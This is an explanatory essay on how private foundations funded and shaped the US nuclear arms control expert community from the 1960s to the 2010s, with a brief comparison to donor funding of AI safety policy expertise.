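# How Philanthropy Built the Nuclear Arms Control Expert Community, and What That Record Implies for AI Safety Policy

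## What are arms control, private foundations and expert communities?

From the 1960s, private foundations helped to train and employ many of the Americans who worked on limiting nuclear weapons. The Ford Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation were the leading funders of university centres, fellowships, research and meetings with Soviet scientists. Scholars still disagree about how much these experts changed and whose interests they served. These questions have become relevant again because a few donors now fund expertise on the risks of artificial intelligence in a similar way. To follow the argument, readers need to know a little nuclear strategy, some American tax law and one idea from political science.

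### Exposed missiles and hidden ones

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. If two hostile countries each have enough nuclear missiles to destroy the other's cities, and neither can shoot missiles down, whether either would dare to attack depends a lot on where the missiles are.

Suppose two rival countries keep their nuclear missiles in the open, at bases that both sides can locate. Whichever fires first may destroy most of the other's missiles, and so prevent most of the retaliation. Since both governments know this, one that never wanted a war may fire in a crisis, or after a blip on a radar screen, because it thinks the other is about to. If the missiles are instead in submarines that nobody can locate, firing first gains nothing, because the retaliation will come anyway. A government that receives an ambiguous warning can then wait to see whether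 it is real.

In the second situation, called strategic stability, neither nuclear power gains by striking first, even in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling did as much as anyone to develop the idea. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compared the case where forces are exposed to attack to a gunfight in the Old West. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not guarantee that both would die, so each had every reason to draw first. Schelling therefore judged a nuclear force by what would survive an attack. On that measure, 200 safe bombers may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

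Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, meant to make war less likely or less destructive without abolishing the weapons. Disarmament means reducing them toward zero. The two approaches lead to different advice about the exposed missiles. A disarmer would tell both sides to scrap them and keep reducing their arsenals. An arms controller would tell both sides to hide or protect their missiles, or to give up only the vulnerable types, and might even object to a deep cut.

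Schelling used arithmetic to support that last piece of advice, which sounds perverse. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to make its retaliation unbearable, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the country has N missiles, the attacker must fire about N × log₂(N/100) missiles at once to cut the survivors to 100.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacker's missiles per defender's missile |
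|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | one half | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | three quarters | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | seven eighths | 2,400 | 3 |

If each side has 200 missiles, a side that fires all of them first leaves its enemy nearly helpless. If each has 800, the same strike leaves the enemy about 400 missiles to fire back. A side that cheated would also have to hide many more extra missiles in the second case for cheating to be worthwhile. Schelling called this a greatly simplified duel and did not offer it as a general argument for arms races. The example also assumes that one missile can destroy at most one other, which stops being true once missiles carry several warheads. It shows only that cutting missile numbers can, under some conditions, make a first strike more tempting.

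If the missiles are already hidden, the arms controller's main job is to keep them hidden. Schelling thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines but should hope the search failed. Disarmers take much less comfort in this arrangement, because the weapons still exist, an accident or a misjudgement could still kill millions, and the peace rests on a standing threat against civilians. Schelling himself likened that threat to an exchange of hostages. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) conceded that stable deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful disarmed world, but replied that a disarmed world might not stay disarmed. When both sides have almost no weapons, a few secret ones bring a large advantage, so a new arms race could be more violent than the old one.

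The central question is therefore whether it is harder to live indefinitely with nuclear weapons without using them, or to abolish them so thoroughly that nobody can rebuild them in time to matter. Calculations about missiles can't settle that. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, the historian Benjamin Wilson adds that the case against disarmament also suited the weapons-research organisations connected to the people who made it.

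Arms control in this sense was a part of military strategy, not a pacifist project. In a 1961 definition reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Schelling and Morton Halperin presented it as an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy", resting on the interest that enemies share in avoiding a war neither wants. Its inventors also wanted more from nuclear weapons than stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) cites a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The memo treated limited nuclear strikes as a way of bargaining with Moscow, which is hard to call stabilising.

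Stability is harder to judge than progress in disarmament, which anyone can measure by counting missiles. A reconnaissance satellite, for example, may warn a defender of an attack or give an attacker a list of targets, so banning it could be a good or a bad idea. In his 1960 essay, Schelling admitted that such questions take a good deal of analysis, that experts would disagree about them, and that wide understanding of the arguments might be nearly impossible to achieve, even inside governments. A policy based on stability therefore needs specialists and money to pay them.

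### What a private foundation may pay for

In American law, a private foundation is a charity that typically has one major source of money, usually a single family or company, and mainly makes grants to others. The IRS, the US tax authority, uses these features to distinguish private foundations from public charities, which include universities, hospitals and organisations that raise money from many donors.

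A foundation with a large endowment answers to its own trustees. It has no voters, customers or shareholders, and it does not need to attract new donors. By law, most foundations must distribute a minimum amount every year, and Inside Philanthropy's *What Is a Private Foundation?* notes that they must disclose every grantee and every amount on a yearly tax form. The form does not explain why the foundation chose those grantees or show whom it turned down. In IRS (2021) statistics, the largest 1 per cent of foundations filing for 2017 held 65 per cent of all foundation assets. A critic quoted in *Philanthropy and global (dis)order*, a British Academy paper, calls big philanthropy "an exercise of power by the wealthy". Defenders usually argue that foundations' independence lets them pay for slow or unpopular work that no politician would support.

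Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations* explains that the Tax Reform Act of 1969 created a tax on several kinds of foundation spending, including attempts to influence legislation. These include promoting a view on a law to legislators or the officials who help write it, and trying to sway public opinion for or against it. Public charities may do some lobbying, but according to an IRS (1999) manual, any amount by a private foundation is taxable, and repeated or flagrant violations can end the foundation's status.

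The exceptions are wide, however. A foundation may publish nonpartisan analysis, study and research, and it may give technical advice when a government body asks for it in writing. According to the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*, it may also hold public discussions of a broad problem before Congress, so long as they do not address the merits of a specific proposal. The law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations* adds that attempts to influence executive branch decisions do not count as lobbying. This matters greatly for nuclear policy, because presidents and their officials decide most questions of negotiating position, deployment and war planning.

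The safe ways for a foundation to affect policy are therefore to fund research, conferences and training. It can fund a physicist's study of whether a missile defence system would work, a conference where she explains her findings to Pentagon officials, and the training of a student who later joins a senator's staff. It would incur the tax if it bought an advertisement asking readers to tell their senators to vote against the system.

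It is less clear how much of the donors' behaviour this explains. Ford was already supporting an arms control study group of Harvard and MIT professors in the early 1960s, well before the Act, so taste and habit must account for some of it. The pattern still held in about 2015, when the charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the field. GiveWell put foundation spending on nuclear weapons issues at roughly $30 million a year and found that most of it went to policy research and advanced education. The largest funder of advocacy was the Ploughshares Fund, which is a public charity rather than a private foundation.

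Grants also differ in how much freedom they give the recipient. A project grant pays for a specific piece of work, such as a two-year study of submarine detection. The recipient can usually choose the method, but the donor has approved the question, and the recipient must apply again to study another. Core support is money that an organisation can spend as it chooses, whether on rent, salaries or a problem that nobody foresaw when the grant began. The donor still has influence over the organisation, because core support runs out and has to be renewed.

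A fellowship pays for an individual's time. Fellows often pick their own subjects, so a funder influences the work mostly by choosing the fellow. Exponent Philanthropy's *What Are Private Foundation Taxable Expenditures* explains that a foundation needs advance IRS approval to make grants to individuals for study or travel. It can therefore be simpler to fund a university and let it choose the fellows.

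An endowment gives the recipient the most independence from the donor, who hands over the capital for good and can no longer threaten to stop paying. Ford gave endowments to some of its university centres in the 1970s. But a $1 million endowment yielding 4 per cent brings in $40,000 a year, which is not enough to pay a professor. Control over the money also passes to the host university, which may have other priorities.

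### Epistemic communities, and who pays them

Political scientists call the kind of group that this money helped to build an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim.

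The arms controllers fit this fairly well. They wanted to avoid nuclear war and believed that vulnerable missiles tempt both sides to strike first. They tested claims with calculations like the one in the table above, and they favored forces and agreements that would remove the temptation.

Haas used the criteria to distinguish epistemic communities from similar groups. Members of a profession share methods and causal beliefs but not necessarily values. Economists are a profession, for example, while Keynesian economists might form an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share a goal but need not share causal beliefs. As a test for telling an interest group from an epistemic community, Haas proposed that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

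Haas expected these experts to matter most when officials are uncertain, especially after a shock, because officials may then not know what their own country's interests are. Experts can narrow the officials' choices by telling them which options are workable. Haas said explicitly that he was studying influence and that a community's consensus need not be true.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), in the same journal issue, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. Adler argued that American experts worked out the theory of arms control, that the US government adopted it, and that the theory then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He also found that the community was several factions with some common ground, and he counted advocates of total disarmament as separate communities.

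None of the four criteria concerns how people join the community or who pays them. Experts might share a belief because the evidence persuaded each of them, or because a donor or the director of a centre hired people who already held it, while doubters failed to find salaries and went into other work. An outsider may be unable to tell which happened. Haas's test is also harder to rely on when a person's job depends on a theory, because that person has a reason not to notice when it fails. Parmar (2012) takes the suspicious view in *Foundation Networks and American Hegemony*, arguing that the major foundations built and sustained networks that supported particular ways of thinking that promoted American dominance.

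Payment alone does not prove this. Every expert is paid by someone, and the other likely funders in this field were the armed services and the weapons makers, who had a more direct stake in the answers. But it is hard to find an observer outside the system. Adler's well-known account of the arms control community's success received research funds from one of that community's own institutions, Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, which Ford money had helped to establish. That is no reason to think his findings wrong.

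AI safety policy is the effort to shape laws, regulations and company practices so that advanced AI systems do not cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. Officials who deal with it are in much the position that Haas described, relying on specialists to explain a technical subject with uncertain consequences. A few donors pay many of those specialists. One of the leading donors is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends Adler's article of that name and likens the scientists and strategists he describes to the effective altruism community. That movement tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and it has supplied much of the staff and funding for AI safety. Arms control and AI safety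 are most alike in their funding. They are less alike in what they try to control, because governments owned the missiles while private companies build and sell the leading AI systems, so AI safety experts have to persuade companies as well as governments.

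## How did foundations create a profession of arms control experts?

The people who worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s already had careers. Most were scientists or economists who had learned about nuclear weapons by working for the government during the Second World War or soon after. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had helped build the atomic bomb, kept consulting for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory while writing articles in favour of arms control. Schelling and several other strategists moved between universities and RAND, a research organisation started in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces.

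Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, had especially good connections. In 1957 he attended the first Pugwash conference, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed the nuclear danger, and he got to know some of the Soviets well. Those contacts made him useful in Washington. According to the Harvard Gazette (2015), he joined a committee that advised President Eisenhower on arms control, sat on Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee, and led an informal group that advised Henry Kissinger, a friend from Harvard, when Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser.

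In the summer of 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Massachusetts, brought people like these together to study arms control. Its journal, *Daedalus*, devoted its autumn issue to the subject. Schelling's essay defending stable deterrence against disarmament first appeared there. The summer study also led to the book in which he and Halperin defined arms control as part of military strategy. The field now had a theory and recognised authors, but still hardly any jobs of its own.

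Universities had not been a dependable home for such work. In 1951 Yale's president objected that the university's institute for international studies was too close to policy, and many of the institute's professors left for Princeton, where the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for a new home. Harvard's Center for International Affairs took up arms control in the early 1960s, with Schelling and Halperin as its main specialists. A later article in The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, criticized their work for staying within the limits of American arms policy.

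Ford's grants in these years went largely to people who were already established. The foundation supported the Harvard and MIT study group, and from 1963 a committee under Doty that met with Soviet scientists, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the committee's papers. Grants like these paid for part of busy professors' time but did not produce new scholars.

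In August 1960 Ford's staff discussed a proposal for something more permanent, an arms control analysis group in Washington. In September 1963 Eric Stevenson and John Teeple completed an internal review of three years of research on arms control and disarmament, and a week later Stevenson sent the international affairs staff a memo on the subject. But "A Need for University Centers?", a Ford paper, dates only from October 1972.

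### The missing successors

By then the founders were getting older. Doty and McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president from 1966 to 1979, both feared that the generation shaped by the war would leave the field with no specialists to replace it, according to Steven Miller's 2000 account of the origins of Doty's program. Miller had joined the program as a young fellow in 1977 and later ran much of it.

The first generation of strategists was partly responsible for the shortage. In *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, an essay drawing on three decades of editing the journal *International Security*, Lynn-Jones notes that many early strategists trained no successors in the universities. Their students tended to join the government or think tanks. The Vietnam War then made the subject unpopular on campus.

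Some younger people understood nuclear weapons, but many worked for the Pentagon or places like RAND. There were far fewer professors who could train more of them and whose salaries did not depend on the armed services. In 1984, Bundy was still complaining that a very large part of the work was done inside government or with government money, and that agencies did not always reward findings they disliked.

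Harvard's Belfer Center, which began as Doty's program, describes the gap in stronger terms and exaggerates it. According to its *Our History*, Doty saw in the early 1970s that universities were not offering courses on arms control and international security. But Stanford had offered a course called "Arms Control and Disarmament" since 1970, and Cornell had started a Peace Studies Program that year.

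Both began partly in response to the Vietnam War. According to CISAC, the Stanford centre that grew out of the course, the course began after three professors met at a campus teach-in and found that students knew little about war or how governments make security policy. Cornell's first research project was a study of civilian casualties from American bombing in Indochina, and the physicists and political scientists who did it opposed the war.

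That made Bundy an odd patron. As national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, he had helped to expand the war. Under Kennedy, he had also opposed the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for informal contacts with Soviet scientists. But he knew Harvard well, having become dean of its Faculty of Arts and Sciences at 34, and he trusted scientists like Doty more than he did mavericks like Szilard. According to local lore, Doty and Bundy sketched the plan for university centres on a napkin, over a pitcher of martinis, at an arms control meeting in Aspen, Colorado. Miller thinks the story might be true.

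Ford's president, Bundy, wanted the program before anyone had applied for a grant. Foundation staff usually review an application, consult outsiders, and send a recommendation to the officers or trustees. Miller writes that Bundy made the program a personal priority and avoided the foundation's normal procedures, which is why it moved so fast. Ford offered large, long-term grants to a few universities that it believed could lead the field. Doty, with his connections at Ford, did not have to spend much time on proposals.

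Bundy convened a panel of consultants with the economist Carl Kaysen (his former White House deputy), the physicist Richard Garwin, the China scholar Allen Whiting and Harold Feiveson. In a 1998 obituary of Bundy, Kaysen recalled that Ford's board appropriated $4.5 million in March 1973 on the basis of the panel's report. But the panel's written recommendations are dated July 1973, four months later. The trustees may have heard a preliminary version, or Kaysen may have misremembered the order after 25 years. If the panel reported only after the appropriation, it could advise Ford on how to run the program but not on whether to have one.

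The Ford Foundation's *Europe and the United States in a changing world* (1973), a 20-page staff report for the same trustees' meeting, covered arms control along with Atlantic relations, East-West relations and international economics.

### Who received the $4.5 million

Ford began with Harvard, MIT, Cornell and a graduate institute in Geneva. It also supported centres at the Australian National University and at the universities of Aberdeen and Lancaster in Britain. In its annual report for 1973, the foundation said it wanted to train scholars and scientists who could offer expert guidance on arms control, and to replenish the field's "intellectual capital", meaning its basic concepts and doctrines.

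Miller puts Harvard's share at $3 million. Cornell received $400,000 over five years. If both sums came out of the March appropriation, Harvard received two-thirds of it, leaving $1.5 million for Cornell and the other recipients.

The accounts do not fully agree. *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, Kendall's May 1977 article in the Harvard student newspaper, described Ford's support for the program since 1973 as "smaller annual grants", which does not sound like a single award of $3 million. Ford may have paid it in yearly instalments, or Miller's figure may include later money. The centre's own publications also differ on when the program started, with some giving 1973 and one giving 1974.

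Kaysen also remembered Stanford, Cornell and MIT creating new centres with Ford's money, but Cornell's program was already three years old by then, and Stanford did not set up a formal centre until 1983. According to CISAC, Ford paid Stanford in 1973 to develop its arms control course and write an accompanying textbook, and a year later added a five-year grant for training, research and outreach.

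The textbook, *International Arms Control: Issues and Agreements*, became the standard text on arms control. It was probably among the cheapest things Ford paid for, relative to the number of people it could reach. A physicist at a college with no arms control specialist could use it to teach a whole class, while a fellowship trains one person.

Grantees had to report to Ford, and one report suggests how freely they wrote. In his introduction to Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, which covers the year to February 1977, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began with the disagreements over what arms control was for. Some people grudgingly accepted it as a step toward disarmament, others hoped it would lead to a global law of nations, and others treated it as a cheaper way to run a military policy.

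Lederberg criticized the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the main arms negotiations between the superpowers. He thought the limits on numbers had at best sped up improvements in the quality of the weapons, and at worst had set a minimum as well as a maximum size for the arsenals. He evidently felt free to criticize SALT to Ford, though one introduction can't settle how much a donor influences its grantees.

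### How Harvard made careers

Harvard's Program for Science and International Affairs, as Doty first named it, supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74. The next year it had a directing staff of four under Doty and 21 research fellows. Miller counted more than 400 fellows in its first 25 years.

Fellows typically stayed for a year or more, working on a dissertation or a policy problem. They presented their research at the program's seminars and could meet officials at conferences, some of which the program ran jointly with the State Department or the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Some fellows also taught. Doty and his two deputies, Albert Carnesale and Michael Nacht, gave an undergraduate course called "Technology, War, and Peace", and at least five members of the research staff were teaching fellows for it in 1977–78, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual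 Report, 1977-1978*.

Steven Miller was one of the five. He was a fellow until 1979, when he joined the program's journal. He became its managing editor in 1981 and eventually ran both the journal and the centre's security program. Bethe and Doty had come to nuclear policy from science, through war work and advisory committees, while Miller could build a whole career inside the institution that had trained him and then help choose the people who came after him.

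Many fellows left for other universities or government. The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* lists the employers, as of 1978, of 41 of the program's former research staff. About half were at universities, as a plan to replace professors required. Seven worked for the US government, including two at the Defense Department, two at the State Department and one at the arms control agency. Others had gone to RAND or the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and eleven worked abroad.

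When Doty was still director, The Harvard Crimson reported that about 35 per cent of the centre's research fellows ended up in Washington, some of them on congressional staffs. On the 1978 list the share is closer to a quarter, even counting those who had gone to Washington think tanks and universities.

It is hard to know how much of this the fellowships caused. Garwin was already a well-known physicist and an adviser to Ford before he spent 1974–75 at the program. People who already wanted government jobs were also more likely to apply. The fellowships may have mattered most to the graduate students, who had no reputation yet and would otherwise have had to find a thesis supervisor and a salary in departments with little interest in missiles.

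Not all of the staff believed in stable deterrence. Randall Forsberg, who soon afterwards started the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race, was a teaching fellow in 1977–78. That year she gave talks such as "Is Disarmament Feasible?" Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, was also there. But the three men who ran the program all regularly advised the government, and they chose what the main course would cover.

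### A journal of its own

Doty started planning a journal almost as soon as he had a program. The Belfer Center's *Paul Doty's Legacy Lives on Through Influential Journal* describes how he went ahead despite colleagues' doubts that it would find readers, and rejected advice to name it "National Security". The first issue of *International Security* appeared in summer 1976. According to Walt's *International Security at Fifty Years* (2026), the journal's founders hoped to revive the academic study of the subject.

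Lynn-Jones recalls that for about its first five years the journal published short pieces of policy advocacy, often with few or no references, and that most were written by established or aspiring policymakers rather than academics, though Schelling and other prominent scholars also contributed. The editors chose such pieces partly because they liked them and partly because the major university departments employed so few people who studied security, the shortage that had worried Doty and Bundy.

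That changed in the early 1980s, when Miller, as managing editor, sought longer research articles by younger scholars. University departments usually hire and promote people for work that other academics have reviewed. Scholars who wrote about conventional war in Europe or the causes of military doctrine had few obvious places to publish, so they struggled to compete with other political scientists for jobs. A refereed journal made it easier for them to compete, and its own academic standing rose as it printed more reviewed research.

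The careers of Barry Posen and Stephen Van Evera show how the fellowships and the journal worked together. Both were writing doctoral theses at the Harvard centre in 1979–80, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1979-1980*. *International Security* published an article by Posen in 1982 and one by Van Evera in 1984, and Van Evera then became its managing editor. The Belfer Center's *International Security Celebrates 25 Years* names both, along with John Mearsheimer, Scott Sagan and Stephen Walt, among the now prominent scholars whose early work the journal published.

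The journal's contribution to the revival is less certain. Walt has credited it with an important part, but he, Miller and Lynn-Jones have written much of this history, and all three have long connections with the journal or its host centre. Memories of Vietnam were fading and relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse, so more students might have taken up the subject anyway. They would still have needed somewhere to study it and publish, and in the 1970s Ford was paying for a good deal of both.

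### Money without an expiry date

In May 1977 The Harvard Crimson reported that Ford would give Harvard $4 million to turn Doty's program into a permanent Center for Science and International Affairs at the Kennedy School of Government. Ira Jackson, an associate dean, called the grant one of the largest gifts in the university's history. The center was to be the first of six research centres at the school.

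According to CISAC, Stanford and three other university centres received endowments from Ford in 1978. Harvard was presumably one of the three, in which case the dates differ by a year. Ford may have announced the endowments well before paying them. In a letter dated December 1978, Ford offered Cornell $500,000 on condition that Cornell add $250,000 and continue supporting the program from its own budget. Cornell later failed to meet these terms. Stanford did not complete its matching contribution until 1983.

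Jackson told Kendall that the school badly wanted an endowment to free the program from "job shop" studies done under government contract, and from "soft" money that outside donors had to renew each year. A job shop makes whatever the customer orders. If the Defense Department commissions a study of whether a new missile can survive an attack, it chooses the question and may keep the answer secret. Researchers who need the next contract also have a reason not to conclude that the missile is a bad idea. A yearly foundation grant gives them more freedom, but makes it risky to promise anybody a job for longer than a year.

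*International Security* is perhaps the clearest example of what permanent funding made possible. According to Lynn-Jones, the journal has relied on support from the centre, which the Ford endowment helped to finance, and has generally had an editor with no teaching duties. That editor could spend weeks helping an unknown author rewrite an article. No government agency would have commissioned this work, and an annual grant might have run out before the author became influential.

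But the endowments were too small to support the centres on their own. At a yield of 4 per cent, $4 million brings in $160,000 a year. That is less than $7,000 for each of the two dozen or so scholars in residence at a time, before any spending on the journal or the conferences. At the same rate, Cornell's $750,000 would yield $30,000 a year, well under half of what the first Ford grant had provided annually.

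So the centres kept raising money, some of it from the government. In 1979–80, when the Harvard centre already had its endowment, its researcher David Deese was running an energy and security study for the Department of Energy, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1979-1980*. Three of the four other projects he managed, all on radioactive waste, also had federal funding.

The leaders also kept their own government work. Carnesale consulted for the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and for the arms control agency. Doty sat on the president's advisory committee on arms control and on the board of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the military. Most of them would have seen nothing wrong with this, because the program existed partly to advise officials. The endowment let the centre refuse a particular contract and stay open, but it did not separate the experts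 from the government they advised, and nobody involved seems to have wanted it to.

### Who knew whom

Ford's relations with its grantees were just as close. Garwin sat on the panel that advised Ford in 1973 and was a fellow at Harvard two years later. Enid Schoettle was a fellow at the same time, then joined the Ford Foundation, and in 1979 wrote its internal review of the arms control program. Carnesale and Nacht both consulted for Ford in 1977–78, while they were helping to run a centre funded largely by Ford. Nacht consulted on international security and arms control. In May 1978 Bundy spoke at the Harvard Arms Control Seminar, where he called the balance of terror "very sturdy indeed", as The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons* reported.

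Ford seems to have been pleased with the results. *The Ford Foundation At Work*, a study of the foundation's methods, subtitles its chapter on arms control "The continuing urgency", whereas its chapter on instructional television has the critical subtitle "Massive oversell".

A defender of Bundy could say that connections like these were unavoidable. In 1973 few Americans outside government understood nuclear weapons in detail, and most of those who did had met on the same advisory committees. Franklin Long, who founded Cornell's program, and Doty had both served on the president's science committee. Any panel competent to judge the applications would have included the applicants' friends. The money also did not go only to people with influence in Washington. Long had lost a nomination to direct the National Science Foundation because he opposed missile defences, and Cornell's program was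 the only American centre with "peace" in its name.

The choice of universities is harder to defend on those grounds. Earlier surveys had found relevant centres at 17 American universities, including Columbia, Princeton, Berkeley and Ohio State. Ford held no open competition, so there is no way to tell whether one of them would have done more with $3 million than Harvard did.

The early choices also had lasting effects, because a centre that can offer fellowships every year continues to decide who enters the field. Harvard's security program had hosted nearly 600 fellows by 2012, when Miller called it "one of the primary arbiters of young talent in the field" in the Belfer Center article on Doty's legacy.

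## Why did foundation money surge in the 1980s and later dry up?

When McGeorge Bundy left the Ford Foundation in 1979, the Carnegie Corporation had spent most of the previous 15 years on domestic causes, and the MacArthur Foundation did not yet have a program on nuclear weapons. Within a few years both were spending more on nuclear expertise than Ford had in the 1970s. The change was partly due to fear, as relations with the Soviet Union got much worse around 1980 and a mass movement in the United States demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons. Each foundation also had a new leader who made the subject a priority, much as Bundy had at Ford.

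David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who had just become president of Carnegie, started a program called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Carnegie Corporation and Russia* (2005) explains that he thought fear and misperception were leading each superpower to adopt policies that frightened the other into doing the same. He was alarmed by reports of how badly senior Soviet leaders misunderstood American policymaking. Between 1983 and 1990 the program spent $50 million, roughly half of it on work related to the Soviet Union.

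This took the field beyond questions that physicists could answer. Physicists could calculate how many missiles would survive an attack, but judging whether Soviet generals might mistake an American exercise for the start of an attack required people who read Russian and knew how the Soviet government made decisions. Carnegie gave large, multi-year grants to Columbia, Stanford, the University of California, MIT and RAND to train such people.

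Foundation money also paid for many meetings. Harvard scholars studied negotiating strategies with the Soviet Foreign Ministry, and the American and Soviet academies of science worked together on how to verify arms agreements. The Aspen Institute held retreats and regular breakfasts where members of Congress could question Soviet specialists.

MacArthur followed in 1984 and spent faster. Ruth Adams, the first director of its peace and security program, had edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for many years. According to Elaine Woo's 2005 obituary of Adams, she helped give $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, or about $19 million a year. Ford's entire 1973 appropriation, spread over several years, was $4.5 million, or a little over $10 million in 1984 prices.

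### A wider field

Ford had chosen a handful of universities, whereas Adams funded both universities, including Harvard and Cornell, and individuals such as Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. She encouraged applications from anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars, few of whom had worked on international security before. An anthropologist might ask how weapons designers come to feel at ease with their work, a question that calculations about missiles can't answer.

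MacArthur also funded fellowships in international peace and security through the Social Science Research Council. The program, which was nearly ten years old in 1994, gave young scholars a way into the subject that did not depend on the directors of the Ford centres, who chose the fellows there.

Other donors were smaller and often more political. In 1981 Sally Lilienthal, a sculptor and philanthropist, invited a few people to her living room in San Francisco to discuss what they could do about the state of the world. According to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), the physicist Owen Chamberlain said that nuclear weapons were a much bigger problem than all the others, and the group agreed to start a foundation. Ploughshares is legally a public charity, not a private foundation, so it can do some lobbying.

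Randall Forsberg, a former teaching fellow at Harvard's Ford-funded program, found her own donors, including the John Merck Fund, which began supporting her Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies in 1986. She had already helped found and lead the freeze movement by then, so this money did not create it. But grassroots peace movements in general received substantial foundation support, according to Pasic's *Foundations In Security*, a late-1990s survey of donors for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund.

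From 1988 the John Merck Fund also supported policy advocates in Washington and residents' groups near nuclear weapons sites in Nevada, Idaho and California. Its *Disarmament Grantmaking* credits the residents' groups with drawing attention to polluted groundwater. In 1999 several of these groups were among 39 organisations that won a settlement requiring more public oversight of how the Department of Energy handled radioactive waste. The residents were also experts, but on pollution and waste from the weapons sites, which the strategists had largely ignored.

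The fund made 482 disarmament grants totalling $16.5 million, an average of about $34,000 each. MacArthur gave more than $20 million between 1987 and 2021 to a single Harvard project, Managing the Atom. The new donors therefore brought in many more kinds of people without displacing the institutions that Ford had favoured. Some of Carnegie's university grants also went to people already in the field. Albert Carnesale, once Paul Doty's deputy, was one of the three men running the Harvard program when Carnegie supported it.

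### Donors on the right

Conservatives also funded experts. In the 1960s conservative foundations supported security studies at the University of Pennsylvania and Georgetown, and after 1967 a conservative-backed centre supported New York University. In a 1991 review, Stephen Walt wrote that scholars usually saw MacArthur and Carnegie as left-wing, Ford as centrist, and the Olin, Smith Richardson and Scaife foundations and the Pew Charitable Trusts as right-wing. Some universities took money from both sides. Harvard had Ford's largest arms control centre and an Olin-funded institute for strategic studies under the political scientist Samuel Huntington.

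It is hard to say exactly how much the conservative donors contributed, partly because recipients did not always publicize their grants. Smith Richardson paid for a Cornell professor's 2002 book on Russia's wars in Chechnya, but its program officer asked him not to acknowledge the grant, so a count based on book acknowledgements would miss it.

Young scholars could thus find a patron whether they doubted the value of arms control or wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Competition among donors meant that Bundy's friends controlled fewer of the ways into the profession, though it did not make any individual donor neutral.

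### After the Soviet collapse

The end of the Cold War removed the danger that had justified most of this spending. Ford turned to social justice and education in the United States. Pew shifted to American public affairs. The Joyce Mertz-Gilmore Foundation narrowed its general peace and security program to the Israeli-Palestinian peace process.

Pasic cites an analysis by Mary Lord that found foundation spending on peace, security and international affairs fell even as total foundation giving rose. He is reluctant to call this a simple decline, because many donors had widened their definition of security to include environmental damage, migration and disease, and some of the money had moved to those subjects. Either way, there was less money for specialists in subjects such as missile guidance.

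Carnegie and MacArthur both stayed in the field but changed what they funded. In 1991 Carnegie replaced its Avoiding Nuclear War program with one on cooperative security. The new program's grants included Harvard research on dismantling Soviet weapons, which was also the purpose of that year's Nunn-Lugar Act. Between 1994 and 1997 Carnegie's work in the former Soviet Union shifted toward ethnic and civil conflict. MacArthur merged six program areas into two, one of which combined global security with sustainability. It ended its institutional support for Cornell's Peace Studies Program, and in 2005 it stopped giving grants for individual research and writing on international security.

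The John Merck Fund left the field in 2001. Its board admired what the disarmament grantees had done but concluded that a foundation of its size was more likely to change environmental policy than governments' nuclear decisions. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, whose Secure World program had also made grants in the field, dissolved at about the same time.

A short revival followed. In 2007 four elder statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world free of nuclear weapons, and two years later President Obama endorsed the aim. The Hewlett Foundation started a nuclear program in 2008. According to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), Hewlett always intended it to be temporary but did not say at the outset when it would end. The program made its last grants in 2014.

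Pasic had argued that foundations could be "a steady beacon" while officials and the public struggled with rapid change. Some supported nuclear work steadily for a decade or more. But a specialist's career lasts about 40 years, and by 2014 few of the 1980s donors had supported nuclear work for even 30 years.

### What Cornell promised

Ford had tried to protect its grantees against this. When it offered Cornell's Peace Studies Program an endowment in 1978, it required the university to give the program an additional sum from its own budget every year, starting at $30,000 and rising over time.

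Frank Rhodes, Cornell's president, accepted and told Bundy that the university would seek more endowment funds, hoping the yearly income would keep up with inflation.

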